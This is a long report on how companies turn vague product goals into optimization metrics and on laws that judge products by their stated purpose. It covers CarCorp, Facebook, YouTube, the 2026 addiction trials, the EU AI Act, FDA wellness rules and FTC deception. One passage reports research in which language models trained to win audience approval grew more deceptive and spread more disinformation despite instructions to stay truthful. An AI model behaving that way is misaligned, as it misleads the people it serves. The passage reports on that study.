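CarCorp's project manager wanted to use machine learning to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Nobody had defined quality. Some colleagues thought it depended on a person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead for a dealer was someone that dealer would finance.

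To predict this, the data scientists needed records of dealers' past decisions, but few dealers shared them because they gained little from it. The team turned instead to credit scores, which dealers relied on heavily. Federal law kept CarCorp from getting exact scores without people's consent, so it had only approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads. Business analysts pointed out that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team set out to predict whether each person's score was above or below 500.

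Quality had come to mean financing, then a dealer's decision, then a credit score, a sequence Passi and Barocas call a chain of proxies. Even the last proxy proved too hard to predict. Many people had credit scores between 476 and 525, and the model was only slightly better than chance at separating those above the threshold from those below it. Free tax data didn't help. The team considered buying better data, but its data scientist couldn't tell whether the data would help without buying it first. Two months later, the company halted the project.

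The choice of proxy would have affected borrowers. Matching people with dealers would have given most of them some chance of a loan, but it would have repeated the dealers' biases. A minimum score of 500 would have excluded people below it, even if dealers had financed similar people before, but it might have introduced dealers to borrowers they usually overlooked. The staff never explicitly debated these consequences. The available data and the cost of getting more influenced their choice much more than their ethical views did.

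Everyone at CarCorp kept using the word "quality" while its practical meaning changed. A company's description of its goal can therefore start a project but have little influence on the final metric. The description was also tied to revenue, because the manager wanted better leads to retain paying customers. This was one unsuccessful project, though Passi and Barocas saw similar negotiations in several others.

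The same kind of translation occurs wherever a goal is vague. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of predicting "creditworthiness" by predicting whether someone will miss a loan payment. Similarly, an employer who wants personable sales staff may settle for applicants with high predicted sales, because sales are easier to record.

### Who decides what needs fixing

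Changes to an existing feed often begin with a complaint. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes a common process in which designers identify an outcome they want more or less of, find a way to measure it, and use the measurement to adjust the system.

After designers noticed that misleading "clickbait" headlines were winning clicks, they looked for measures that were harder to game. Yahoo and Facebook measured how long people spent on a page before returning to the feed, and Facebook also compared clicks with shares. But simple formulas missed much of what people meant by clickbait, so companies had people label examples and trained models to recognize more of it.

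A company can use such a model to include the amount of clickbait in the training objective, to favor new versions of the feed that show less of it, or to push individual items down the page.

A product's description probably has the most influence when designers decide what counts as a problem. Spotify, for example, has to satisfy musicians as well as listeners. It has called a playlist "fair" if it includes artists at different levels of popularity. Designers who thought of the service as a personal radio station might never have measured that kind of fairness.

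Stray and colleagues criticize the process for favoring problems that designers and their friends happen to notice, and for giving too much weight to designers' moral views. Users seldom take part. At CarCorp, managers, business analysts and data scientists negotiated the metric, and dealers influenced it by withholding data. Loan applicants had no part in the discussions.

### Why quick metrics win

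A team may agree that well-being is the right goal and still choose clicks, because it has to decide next week whether to release a new feature. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) explain this in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which grew out of a workshop for 18 people from seven large platforms, several universities and a research institute.

They point out that "platforms maximize X" can mean four different things. X may be a headline goal for a team or the whole company. It may be a measure that staff track over six to twelve months by comparing most users with a group that doesn't get the new features. It may be a launch metric, which a team checks in a one- or two-week experiment. Or it may be one of the predictions in the ranking formula. A company can use a different metric for each purpose.

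Ranking changes seldom move broad measures such as well-being or political polarization by more than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's answers vary.) To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

n = 16 ÷ d²

answers from each of two groups. An effect of 0.05 requires about 6,400 answers per group, and an effect of 0.01 requires 160,000. If only one user in a hundred answers the survey, the company has to ask 16 million people in each group. Clicks, by contrast, arrive from nearly everyone without a survey.

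Facebook tried such a measurement after it began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions". In 2018 it surveyed 100,000 people, some of whom had not received the recent changes to their feeds for six months, and found no difference in general well-being between them and the others. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey could probably have detected an effect as small as about 0.02 standard deviations. In another test that year, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. An internal document from 2020 said that measures of users' feelings about the company were often "too noisy" to guide everyday decisions.

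Cunningham and colleagues caution that ranking could still affect well-being despite such results. An experiment on individual users misses effects that spread between people or through publishers, who may change what they produce for everyone. Even so, a manager with two weeks to decide gets little guidance from a measure that hardly moves.

Short tests can also favor the wrong version. Facebook removed several quality measures, including its penalty for clickbait, from some users' feeds. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube's watch time was down 0.5% three weeks after it demoted tabloid videos, and rose only later. A company that used only a two-week launch test would probably have kept the clickbait and the tabloid videos.

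Other businesses face the same problem. Jannach (2022) explains in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* that a hotel site can increase bookings immediately by recommending discounted rooms, at the expense of later profit. A music service can avoid skips by playing artists people already know, but listeners who never discover anyone new may eventually leave.

Surveys about individual posts are more practical than surveys about people's lives. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used them, and several said that the answers predicted by at least one of their models correlated with long-term retention. But the predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Much of this evidence is private, so outsiders rely on what the participants were willing to share.

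### How staff targets keep a metric in place

Once a company has judged its employees by a metric, replacing the metric means changing their goals as well as the software. In 2013 YouTube set what it called a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, according to *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026). That was nearly eight times its viewing in mid-2012. The goal came after YouTube had already made watch time the basis of its recommendations, but it gave staff a reason to defend that choice for several years.

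Facebook came to protect its meaningful-interactions metric in a similar way. By 2020, it could reject a change that reduced the spread of false content just because the change materially lowered the metric.

Senior executives can override such targets. Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in August 2026 that "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months". Béjar is a prominent critic of the company and has testified against it at four trials. He acknowledged that he had not worked directly with Mark Zuckerberg when he returned as an outside contractor from 2019 to 2021. If he is right, the negotiations that settled CarCorp's metric are a poor guide to Meta's most important goals, which the chief executive could set himself.

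### Time-spent goals on trial

The social media trials of 2026 made some of these goals public. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley sued Meta and YouTube, claiming they had designed their products to addict children. New Mexico and a coalition of states brought separate cases against Meta.

Zuckerberg had told Congress that he didn't give Instagram's staff goals for increasing the time people spent on the app. At the trial in Los Angeles, Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed him internal "milestones" that projected daily use per person would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). Zuckerberg replied that Meta had once set goals for time but later decided to focus on "utility and value instead".

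He was more specific about the dates in a deposition that jurors watched in New Mexico. He said time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" until Meta moved to other metrics sometime in 2017 (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). This fits the internal Facebook documents, in which the News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal that November.

The older goals included children. Lanier presented documents about increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which has a minimum age of 13, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of an email more than ten years old.

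Zuckerberg's testimony and the later milestones don't necessarily contradict each other. A milestone may be a forecast, and a 15% rise in daily use could be what Meta expected from improvements it was making for other reasons. A milestone becomes a target if managers use it to judge teams or approve launches. Zuckerberg's denial concerned team goals, which are only one of the four ways a company can maximize a metric. Meta could stop setting such goals and still use viewing time in launch tests or ranking, and its own descriptions of Facebook's ranking include predicted viewing time among the inputs.

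Lanier also showed jurors a remark by Meta insiders, quoted in California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*, that the algorithm was "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement". The remark shows what some employees believed about the system, but a record of the training objective or launch criteria would be better evidence of how it worked.

YouTube's Cristos Goodrow defended the billion-hour goal in the same courtroom. Lawyers had just shown him company documents that made engagement a performance priority. He said YouTube is "not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). Lanier added that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price. That gave him an interest in the company's growth, but it doesn't show that anyone paid him for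 reaching a particular number of hours.

Both executives treated time as a proxy for value. Zuckerberg said that if something is valuable, people will do it more. Lanier asked whether people might also do something more because they were addicted. Zuckerberg conceded that this was possible but didn't think it applied in this case. The companion-app experiments give a small example, since people who stayed longer after a manipulative farewell didn't enjoy the chat more. However a company describes its product, people may spend more time on it because they value it or because they feel compelled to, and a count of minutes is the same in either case.

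The Los Angeles verdict doesn't settle what the companies trained their models to do. Jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their apps and in failing to warn users, and awarded Kaley and her mother $6 million. Both companies said they would appeal, according to ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026). Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* dates the verdict to March and reports that the jurors didn't find Zuckerberg credible. New Mexico's case cost Meta $942 million in damages and penalties, and a court ordered changes to its platforms in the state.

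In August, Meta agreed to pay the coalition of states up to $17 billion over ten years. The proposed settlement, which needed court approval, would limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent lifted the limit. It would also let them choose a feed without personalized ranking, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The announced terms don't specify what Meta's ranking models should optimize.

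### The cases compared

The evidence that a description influenced a metric varies widely from one company to another.

| Case | Self-description | Metric | Entry point | Evidence for the link | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, 2012–2015 | Internet television | Viewing time, retention | Launch tests | Weak: executives justified the metrics by subscriptions | Subscription revenue, new streaming data |
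| YouTube, 2012 | Rival to television | Watch time | Training labels, later a staff goal | Moderate: a post five months after the change gave television as one reason | Misleading thumbnails, advertising |
| Facebook, 2018 | A place to connect with friends | Meaningful social interactions | Ranking weights, launch tests | Fairly strong: the team adopted the phrase a month before it set the weights | Falling comments and posts |
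| XiaoIce, 2014–2018 | Empathetic companion | Turns per session | Rating labels, launch tests | Weak: the paper linking them came four years after launch | Turns are easy to count |
| Chai, 2023 | Friends, mentors and characters, as entertainment | Whether users keep talking | Reward model | Moderate: the researchers called engagement critical to entertainment | Retention, free labels |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Assistant | Thumbs-up, daily return | Reward signal, A/B test | Weak: OpenAI publicly justified daily return only afterwards | Competition, easily collected data |
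| Claude, 2026 | Helpful assistant | Agreement with written principles | Training examples and rankings | Strong for the principles, unknown for launch metrics | Income from businesses and subscribers |
| Metaculus | Forecasting platform | Accuracy | Users' scores, not model training | Moderate: the scores measure what the site says it offers | Resolved questions make accuracy easy to check |
| Kalshi | Financial exchange | Trading volume | No known use in training | Weak: no public launch tests or ranking code | Fees, favorable regulation |

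The link between self-description and metric is most direct at Anthropic because the company uses its written principles in training. Among the feeds, the evidence is best for Facebook because its internal notes are dated. But even there, the phrase and the metric may both have been responses to a fall in engagement.

### Revenue and available data

A firm's revenue model may explain both its product description and its metric. A video service that sells advertising earns more when people watch for longer, so its managers might both compare it with television and measure minutes watched. But if the revenue model alone determined the metric, companies with the same revenue model should choose similar metrics.

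Firms that make money the same way don't always choose the same metric. YouTube and Facebook both sold advertising in late 2017, but YouTube was combining watch time with satisfaction while Facebook was giving more weight to comments. Netflix had no advertising, but it also used viewing time in its launch tests. A firm's source of revenue seems to rule out metrics that would damage the business, but not to determine which of the remaining metrics it uses.

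A company could have a long-term commercial reason to want young users even if it lost money on them for years. Zuckerberg testified that teenagers provide less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. But according to an internal document from 2020, people who joined Facebook at 11 were four times as likely to keep coming back as older users.

The differences between YouTube and Facebook don't prove that their descriptions mattered. YouTube mostly showed videos and Facebook had many posts from friends, so each description may simply have reported what people already did there. As its feeds filled with videos from strangers, Meta came to report mostly views and time spent, which supports this explanation.

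At CarCorp, the available data clearly shaped the metric. The team wanted to predict dealers' decisions but switched to credit scores because it lacked the records to do so. Netflix moved away from star ratings once it began streaming, in large part because streaming gave it new data.

But companies can decide what data to collect. YouTube paid to survey viewers even though it already had their clicks and minutes watched. CarCorp's data scientists urged their colleagues to collect more dealer decisions. A company that takes its promise of satisfaction or useful advice seriously can spend money to measure whether it delivers, so the lack of a good metric sometimes reflects the company's earlier priorities.

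### Competition

Competition may leave a company little choice of metric. Instagram and Twitter moved from chronological feeds to ranking by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit made a similar change in 2021. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. These results suggest that a company that went back to a chronological feed on its own could lose users to its rivals.

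OpenAI also had competitors in mind when it set a target for daily users in October 2025 and called for "better use of user signals" that December. It still described ChatGPT as an assistant, even as it came under more pressure to make people prefer it.

Competition explains why companies copy a successful metric better than it explains who adopts one first. Competitors can also make different choices. Anthropic and OpenAI compete directly but made opposite decisions about advertising. Facebook turned away from professional video in 2018 even though people were watching more of it and YouTube was a strong competitor. Perhaps Anthropic and Facebook were looking for a different way to compete, in which case their self-descriptions would be part of their business strategy.

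### Descriptions written afterwards

Companies often describe the same product differently to different audiences. Tarleton Gillespie examined the word "platform" in *The Politics of 'Platforms'* (2010). YouTube could call itself a platform to users who wanted a place to speak, to advertisers who wanted a place to sell, and to lawmakers who might otherwise hold it responsible for what its users posted. Using the same word for all three helped the company avoid choosing among these roles.

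Philip Napoli and Robyn Caplan (2017) studied a similar denial in *Why Media Companies Insist They're Not Media Companies*. Technology companies argued that they weren't media companies because they didn't produce content, employed mostly engineers and let algorithms select what people saw. Napoli and Caplan replied that distributing other people's work has long been part of the media business, and that people make editorial choices when they design an algorithm. They also argued that companies benefit from the denial, since investors tend to value technology companies more highly and media companies face more regulation.

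A newer example comes from Los Angeles, where YouTube's lawyer, Luis Li, told the jury that Kaley wasn't addicted to YouTube and that YouTube wasn't social media (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Google lawyer on YouTube*). Goodrow likewise said that YouTube wasn't a forum for friends to connect. This is consistent with YouTube's earlier comparison with television, but the company stressed its difference from social networks when jurors were deciding whether its product resembled Instagram.

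A description written for a jury in 2026 can't have shaped a metric from 2012. The same is true of Meta's claim to be an entertainment company, which helped its antitrust defense after its feeds had filled with video. Internal descriptions are usually more useful than advertisements or legal arguments for finding what influenced a metric. CarCorp's staff heard their project manager talk about lead quality before they chose a proxy, so his words could have affected their choice.

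Companies can choose the wording of a survey to support a decision they already favor. Cunningham and colleagues write that platforms can test different questions until they find an innocuous one that justifies a controversial change. Former employees have claimed that Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the technical goal came before the appealing phrase, though users might assume that the phrase inspired the goal.

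Facebook's "meaningful interactions" metric is the best counterexample to the idea that the metric comes before the description, because the News Feed team had the phrase before it set the weights. Facebook may have wanted more comments from the beginning, but the phrase probably still led it to give comments from strangers less weight.

### Changing the objective on its own

Experiments give firmer evidence about what happens after a company chooses a metric. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would say they were worth their time. Views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another test, Facebook began using predictions of which posts people would dislike, based on signals such as clicking the "x" to hide a post. "Viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%, and people's ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%. The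 users and available posts were the same, so the changes in what people saw came from the new objectives.

Comparisons with chronological feeds are harder to interpret. Twitter users who kept a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, and about 8% more of their views were of "marginally abusive" posts. In the 2020 experiments, chronological ranking raised the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the companies' normal feeds used quality measures as well as engagement, and the chronological feeds partly removed those measures, so these results don't show that ranking by engagement protects people from bad content.

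An outside audit of Twitter, now X, was less favorable to engagement. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the posts the platform's algorithm chose for about 800 people with the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% attacked a political out-group, compared with 38%. People did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose.

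The researchers then reordered posts by what people said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility toward the other side, but it may also have shown people more of what their own side thought. Ranking posts by what people say they want therefore isn't neutral either.

Changing the objective can also affect what a language model writes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users, all played by other language models. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. In the simulated elections, votes rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation nearly tripled. The models were instructed to stay truthful, but training for the audience's approval weakened the effect of those instructions.

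Simulated audiences may be easier to fool than real ones, or may reward different things, so these percentages don't predict what a particular company's model will do. But they show that a model instructed to be honest can become less honest when its training rewards winning. A company's statement that its product is truthful would provide little protection if it were only in the instructions and didn't affect the reward.

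These experiments all changed the metric and measured the result, so none tested whether changing the product's description would lead engineers to choose a different metric. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same product, user data and revenue figures, then telling half of them that they were building a rival to television and the other half that they were helping people find something worth watching. If the first group chose minutes watched more often, that would be evidence that the description had influenced the choice.

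## Laws that judge a product by what its maker says it is for

In some areas of law, a company's description of its product determines which rules the product has to meet. The same software may need years of testing under one description and none under another. The description therefore has practical consequences before launch, even if the company's engineers ignored it when they chose a metric.

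### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning the companies that market them under their own names. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, a concept that EU lawmakers took from product safety law, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, technical documents and "promotional or sales materials and statements", so advertisements count as evidence of purpose too.

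A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and elections. For the listed uses, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make intended purpose the only criterion, apart from an exemption for minor tasks such as preparatory work. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, when it may have no users whose behavior could be studied.

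The draft's election examples show that a system's classification can depend heavily on its purpose. Suppose three chatbots run on the same language model. The one a party uses to persuade people to support its candidate is high-risk, but the one an election authority uses to tell people where and when to vote is not. The third compares a voter's opinions with the parties' positions and names the closest match. It is also high-risk, because a personal recommendation can steer the voter. Advertising a system as a way to influence votes is enough to make it high-risk, and the European Commission considers it "immaterial" whether the system changes anybody's vote.

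Under the draft, a provider also can't avoid the high-risk label just by adding a human reviewer or by splitting a system into modules that look harmless on their own. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough either if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them.

This is awkward for companies that sell general-purpose assistants. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, puts more of the responsibility on customers, arguing that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT determines its specific use and so may take on a provider's duties. An employer that set up ChatGPT to rank job applicants could take on those duties, for example. But under the draft, OpenAI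 could also have duties if it advertised ChatGPT for hiring.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

### Which accuracy to declare

Intended purpose also affects how a company must measure a high-risk system. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. Under *Article 15*, the provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used. The article doesn't prescribe a metric, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory text, ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the intended purpose and the state of the art.

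The choice of metric can make a large difference. Suppose 100 of 1,000 job applicants are suitable, and a screening tool shortlists 80 people, 60 of whom are suitable. Its accuracy is 94%, because it has classified 940 people correctly (the 60 suitable people it shortlisted and the 880 unsuitable people it rejected). A tool that rejected everybody would have an accuracy of 90%. Of the people on the shortlist, 75% are suitable, but the tool has found only 60% of the suitable applicants.

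A company that promises employers a reliable shortlist could reasonably declare the 75%. One that promises never to overlook talent should declare the 60%. If it declared only the 94%, an official who compared its advertisement with its instructions could object.

An accuracy metric is still not a training objective. The hiring tool's developers might have trained it to copy past recruiters' decisions, which could explain why it misses suitable people. Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to state what the system "is designed to optimise for". The company doesn't have to publish this documentation but must give it to the authorities if they ask, and an official could then check whether the objective matches the stated purpose. These duties don't apply to systems that aren't high-risk.

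### The 2026 amendments

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. National Law Review reports that the amendments took effect on July 27. The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but now apply from December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products have moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same dates.

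The amendments also give more weight to the provider's own account of a component, which now has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software meant solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance doesn't qualify. Lawmakers wanted to keep the high-risk category from growing too wide, but the change gives manufacturers a reason to describe a borderline feature as a convenience.

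For sexual images, lawmakers looked beyond the maker's stated purpose. A ban in force since December 2, 2026 covers AI systems whose makers intend them to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers systems that make such images as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the provider hasn't taken adequate precautions. Calling an app a general photo editor therefore wouldn't protect its maker.

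### One chatbot under two labels

In American device law, a few words can change a product's status. Software is not a medical device if its maker intends it for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. Congress wrote this exclusion into law in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration's *General Wellness* (2026) explains how the agency applies it to low-risk products.

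The maker of a chatbot that teaches breathing exercises and helps people question anxious thoughts could advertise it as a way to relax and manage everyday stress. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists claims about relaxation and stress among those the FDA accepts as general wellness. If the product is also low-risk, the maker can launch it without showing the FDA that it works.

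If the maker advertises the same chatbot as a treatment for anxiety disorder, it no longer counts as a wellness product, as Moen (2026) explains in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*. It becomes a medical device, and the company would normally need FDA authorization and evidence from patients. The claim would probably make it a medical device in the EU too. If it needed an outside assessment there, it would also be a high-risk AI system from August 2028.

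The label can influence which version of the model the company releases. Suppose its engineers have trained two versions and tested them on people with anxiety, using a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. These figures are invented:

| Version | Change in conversation length | Average fall in anxiety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | +20% | 1 point |
| B | None | 4 points |

A company selling a wellness app could release A because people used it more, and might never run the questionnaire. A company seeking authorization for a treatment would need B, since a one-point fall might be too small to matter to patients. But neither label determines how the model is trained. The treatment's maker could still reward its model for longer conversations, as long as the finished product passed the clinical test.

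So far, no company has taken a chatbot of this kind through the medical route. Moen, who writes for a wellness app company, counted 1,614 authorized AI-enabled devices in September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition. The FDA had cleared software for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia in July, but that product isn't conversational AI. The count doesn't show whether companies are avoiding the medical label, have applied and failed, or haven't finished their trials.

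The agency is still working out what to require. Moen found no public follow-up to an advisory meeting on mental health chatbots in November 2025. But in August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices generally, asking how it should assess risk, evaluate products before sale and monitor them afterwards. It received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

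Careful wording doesn't guarantee an exemption. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a law firm bulletin on JD Supra, warns that labels, claims or functions can each bring a product under the FDA's supervision. If the stress chatbot asked users about their symptoms and told them they had panic disorder, the company would struggle to argue that it sold only relaxation. Since August 2025, Illinois law has also prohibited companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional provides it, so the treatment claim could be illegal there even if the wellness claim was not.

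### California's test of what a chatbot can do

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, defines a companion chatbot by what the software can do. The definition covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The anxiety chatbot would probably qualify under either label if it remembered its users and talked to them like a friend.

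The law's exemptions depend on how people use the software and on what it can't do. One covers bots used only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical assistance. Another covers characters in video games, if they talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A third covers voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain relationships and don't tend to provoke emotional responses.

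A game company that wants the exemption therefore has to limit its characters' conversation, not just change the name on the app store. An AI company can't rely on calling its product an assistant either, because an assistant that remembers its users and consoles them after a divorce can meet social needs. The exemption for technical help includes the word "only", so the company can't claim it just because most of its users ask about spreadsheets.

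The same breadth brings in products that few people would call companions. A language tutor may remember that a student has a new dog and ask about it in Spanish. A fitness coach may offer encouragement every morning for a year. Both could arguably meet a social need, though their makers want people to learn a language or run farther. The phrase "social needs" is also vague, so a developer may not know whether the law applies until a court interprets it.

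These mistakes matter less because the duties are light. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, they must also give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. A language tutor could meet these duties without changing its lessons, and the maker of a companion app could meet them while still rewarding its model for keeping people talking, since the law doesn't regulate the training objective.

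People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Operators don't have to send the state annual reports on crisis referrals until July 2027, so the law's first year has produced no official figures on how often chatbots direct people to help.

New York's companion law, which took effect in November 2025, depends more on the maker's intentions. It covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters. It exempts systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Because the exemption depends partly on marketing, a company has a reason to advertise a talkative assistant as an office tool, although it would also have to show that it designed the assistant for that work. New York's definition would cover fewer language tutors, but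 it might also exclude some assistants that people use as companions.

### When a promise about an objective is deceptive

Deception law covers a company's description of how it builds a product as well as its claims about what the product does. The Federal Trade Commission can act if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency, which set out this test in a 1983 policy statement, doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

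Most slogans are too vague to judge a product by. Replika's "The AI companion who cares" would be hard to prove false in court. OpenAI's promise, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", is specific enough to check against a reward signal or launch criteria.

The Commission would first have to establish what reasonable users understand by the promise. Literal truth isn't a complete defense, because the Commission considers the overall impression. It could argue that ordinary people take the promise to mean that OpenAI doesn't try to make them use ChatGPT more. OpenAI could answer that it had said publicly five months earlier that it watched whether people came back. A survey asking users what they thought the promise meant would help settle the question.

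To prove the promise false, investigators would need internal records, such as launch reviews, from when OpenAI was making the promise. The April 2025 update came before then, so it wouldn't count. Longer average sessions wouldn't prove much by themselves, because people might be giving ChatGPT harder tasks.

Materiality would probably be easier to show. The Commission usually presumes that explicit claims matter to consumers, and OpenAI made this claim while asking people to accept advertising. The company could still try to show that hardly anyone read the post or cared about the promise.

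The Commission has already challenged a company's account of how it trained a model. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing found 53% on general content. Workado had also said that it developed the tool with a wide range of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the complaint, the model was trained or fine-tuned to work only on academic writing. The company settled and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. That case was about training data, and outsiders could detect the problem by testing the tool's accuracy. An undisclosed reward for longer sessions could be much harder to notice.

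Twitter paid a $150 million penalty in 2022 over a false statement of purpose. It had asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then also used them to target advertising. The government could demand a penalty because Twitter had violated a 2011 order. For a first offense, the Federal Trade Commission often gets only an order to stop, with fines if the company breaks it.

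The case closest to OpenAI's promise is the lawsuit that a coalition of states brought against Meta in 2023. The states alleged that Meta had deceived the public by denying that it designed its apps to induce compulsive and extended use by young people. To prove this, they would have had to compare the company's statements with its internal goals and design decisions. Meta agreed to settle in August 2026, so the courts are unlikely to decide whether those denials were false.

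### Narrower claims with the same objective

Lawyers already advise companies to consider these rules when describing their products. After the FDA updated its guidance, Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) told makers of wellness products to check that their claims, labels and marketing "focus only on general wellness". In Europe, Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) recommended a single strategy for contracts and promotional material so that a company doesn't accidentally put its system in the high-risk category.

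This is ordinary legal advice, and often good for customers. If a chatbot has never been shown to treat anxiety, its maker should stop claiming that it does. Faegre Drinker also tells companies to make sure that a product's design, as well as its wording, fits the wellness category. But a company can delete "anxiety" from its website without changing the reward model. Users may keep turning to the app for help with a disorder, while the company no longer has to measure whether they improve.

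Deception law can discourage companies from disclosing their objectives. A company that promises not to optimize for time spent gives regulators a claim to test, which it could usually avoid by saying nothing about its objectives. Stronger enforcement could therefore reduce useful disclosures as well as false promises, unless another law requires companies to disclose their objectives.

An app that narrows its claim to relaxation may have trouble persuading doctors to recommend it or insurers to pay for it. The FDA is running a pilot program for digital devices used alongside supervised treatment, including treatment for depression and anxiety, which could make the medical label more attractive. A company that expects to earn enough from patients and insurers may decide to collect the evidence for a medical claim.

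There is also a good argument for relying on stated purposes. A company has to know its duties before it launches, and it can't foresee everything people will do with a general tool. A language model that can summarize a novel can also rank job applicants, grade essays and assess loan applications. If these abilities alone made a model high-risk, nearly every capable chatbot would qualify, even if nobody used it for such work. A stated purpose also helps officials test whether a system is accurate enough, which they can't judge without knowing what it is supposed to do.

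That argument works best when authorities compare the company's words with its product. The EU's draft guidelines would have them do this by reading advertisements, examples and terms of service together. The argument is weaker when a harm comes from the training objective and can occur however the product is described. A chatbot rewarded for keeping people talking may discourage them from leaving whether its maker calls it a therapist, a wellness coach or a friend.

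## Reviews and limits that apply before an objective is fixed

A chatbot can follow every rule that applies to its product label and still learn to prolong conversations. To prevent that, someone has to question the objective itself. This is much easier before training, when a company can change the objective by rewriting a page or collecting different training labels. Once engineers have trained a model and an A/B test has shown users returning more often, changing the objective means giving up that gain.

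| Stage | What people can still change | Levers that act here | Before the objective is set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product definition | What the product is for | Corporate charter, impact assessment | Yes |
| Choice of metric | The objective | Written objective review, legal limits on engagement signals | Yes |
| Before training | Labels, rewards and their weights | Review of training data and rewards | Only just |
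| Before launch | Which version to release, if any | Risk assessment, guardrail metrics, testers' veto | No |
| After launch or harm | The next version | Fines, lawsuits, long-term experiments | Only for the next model |

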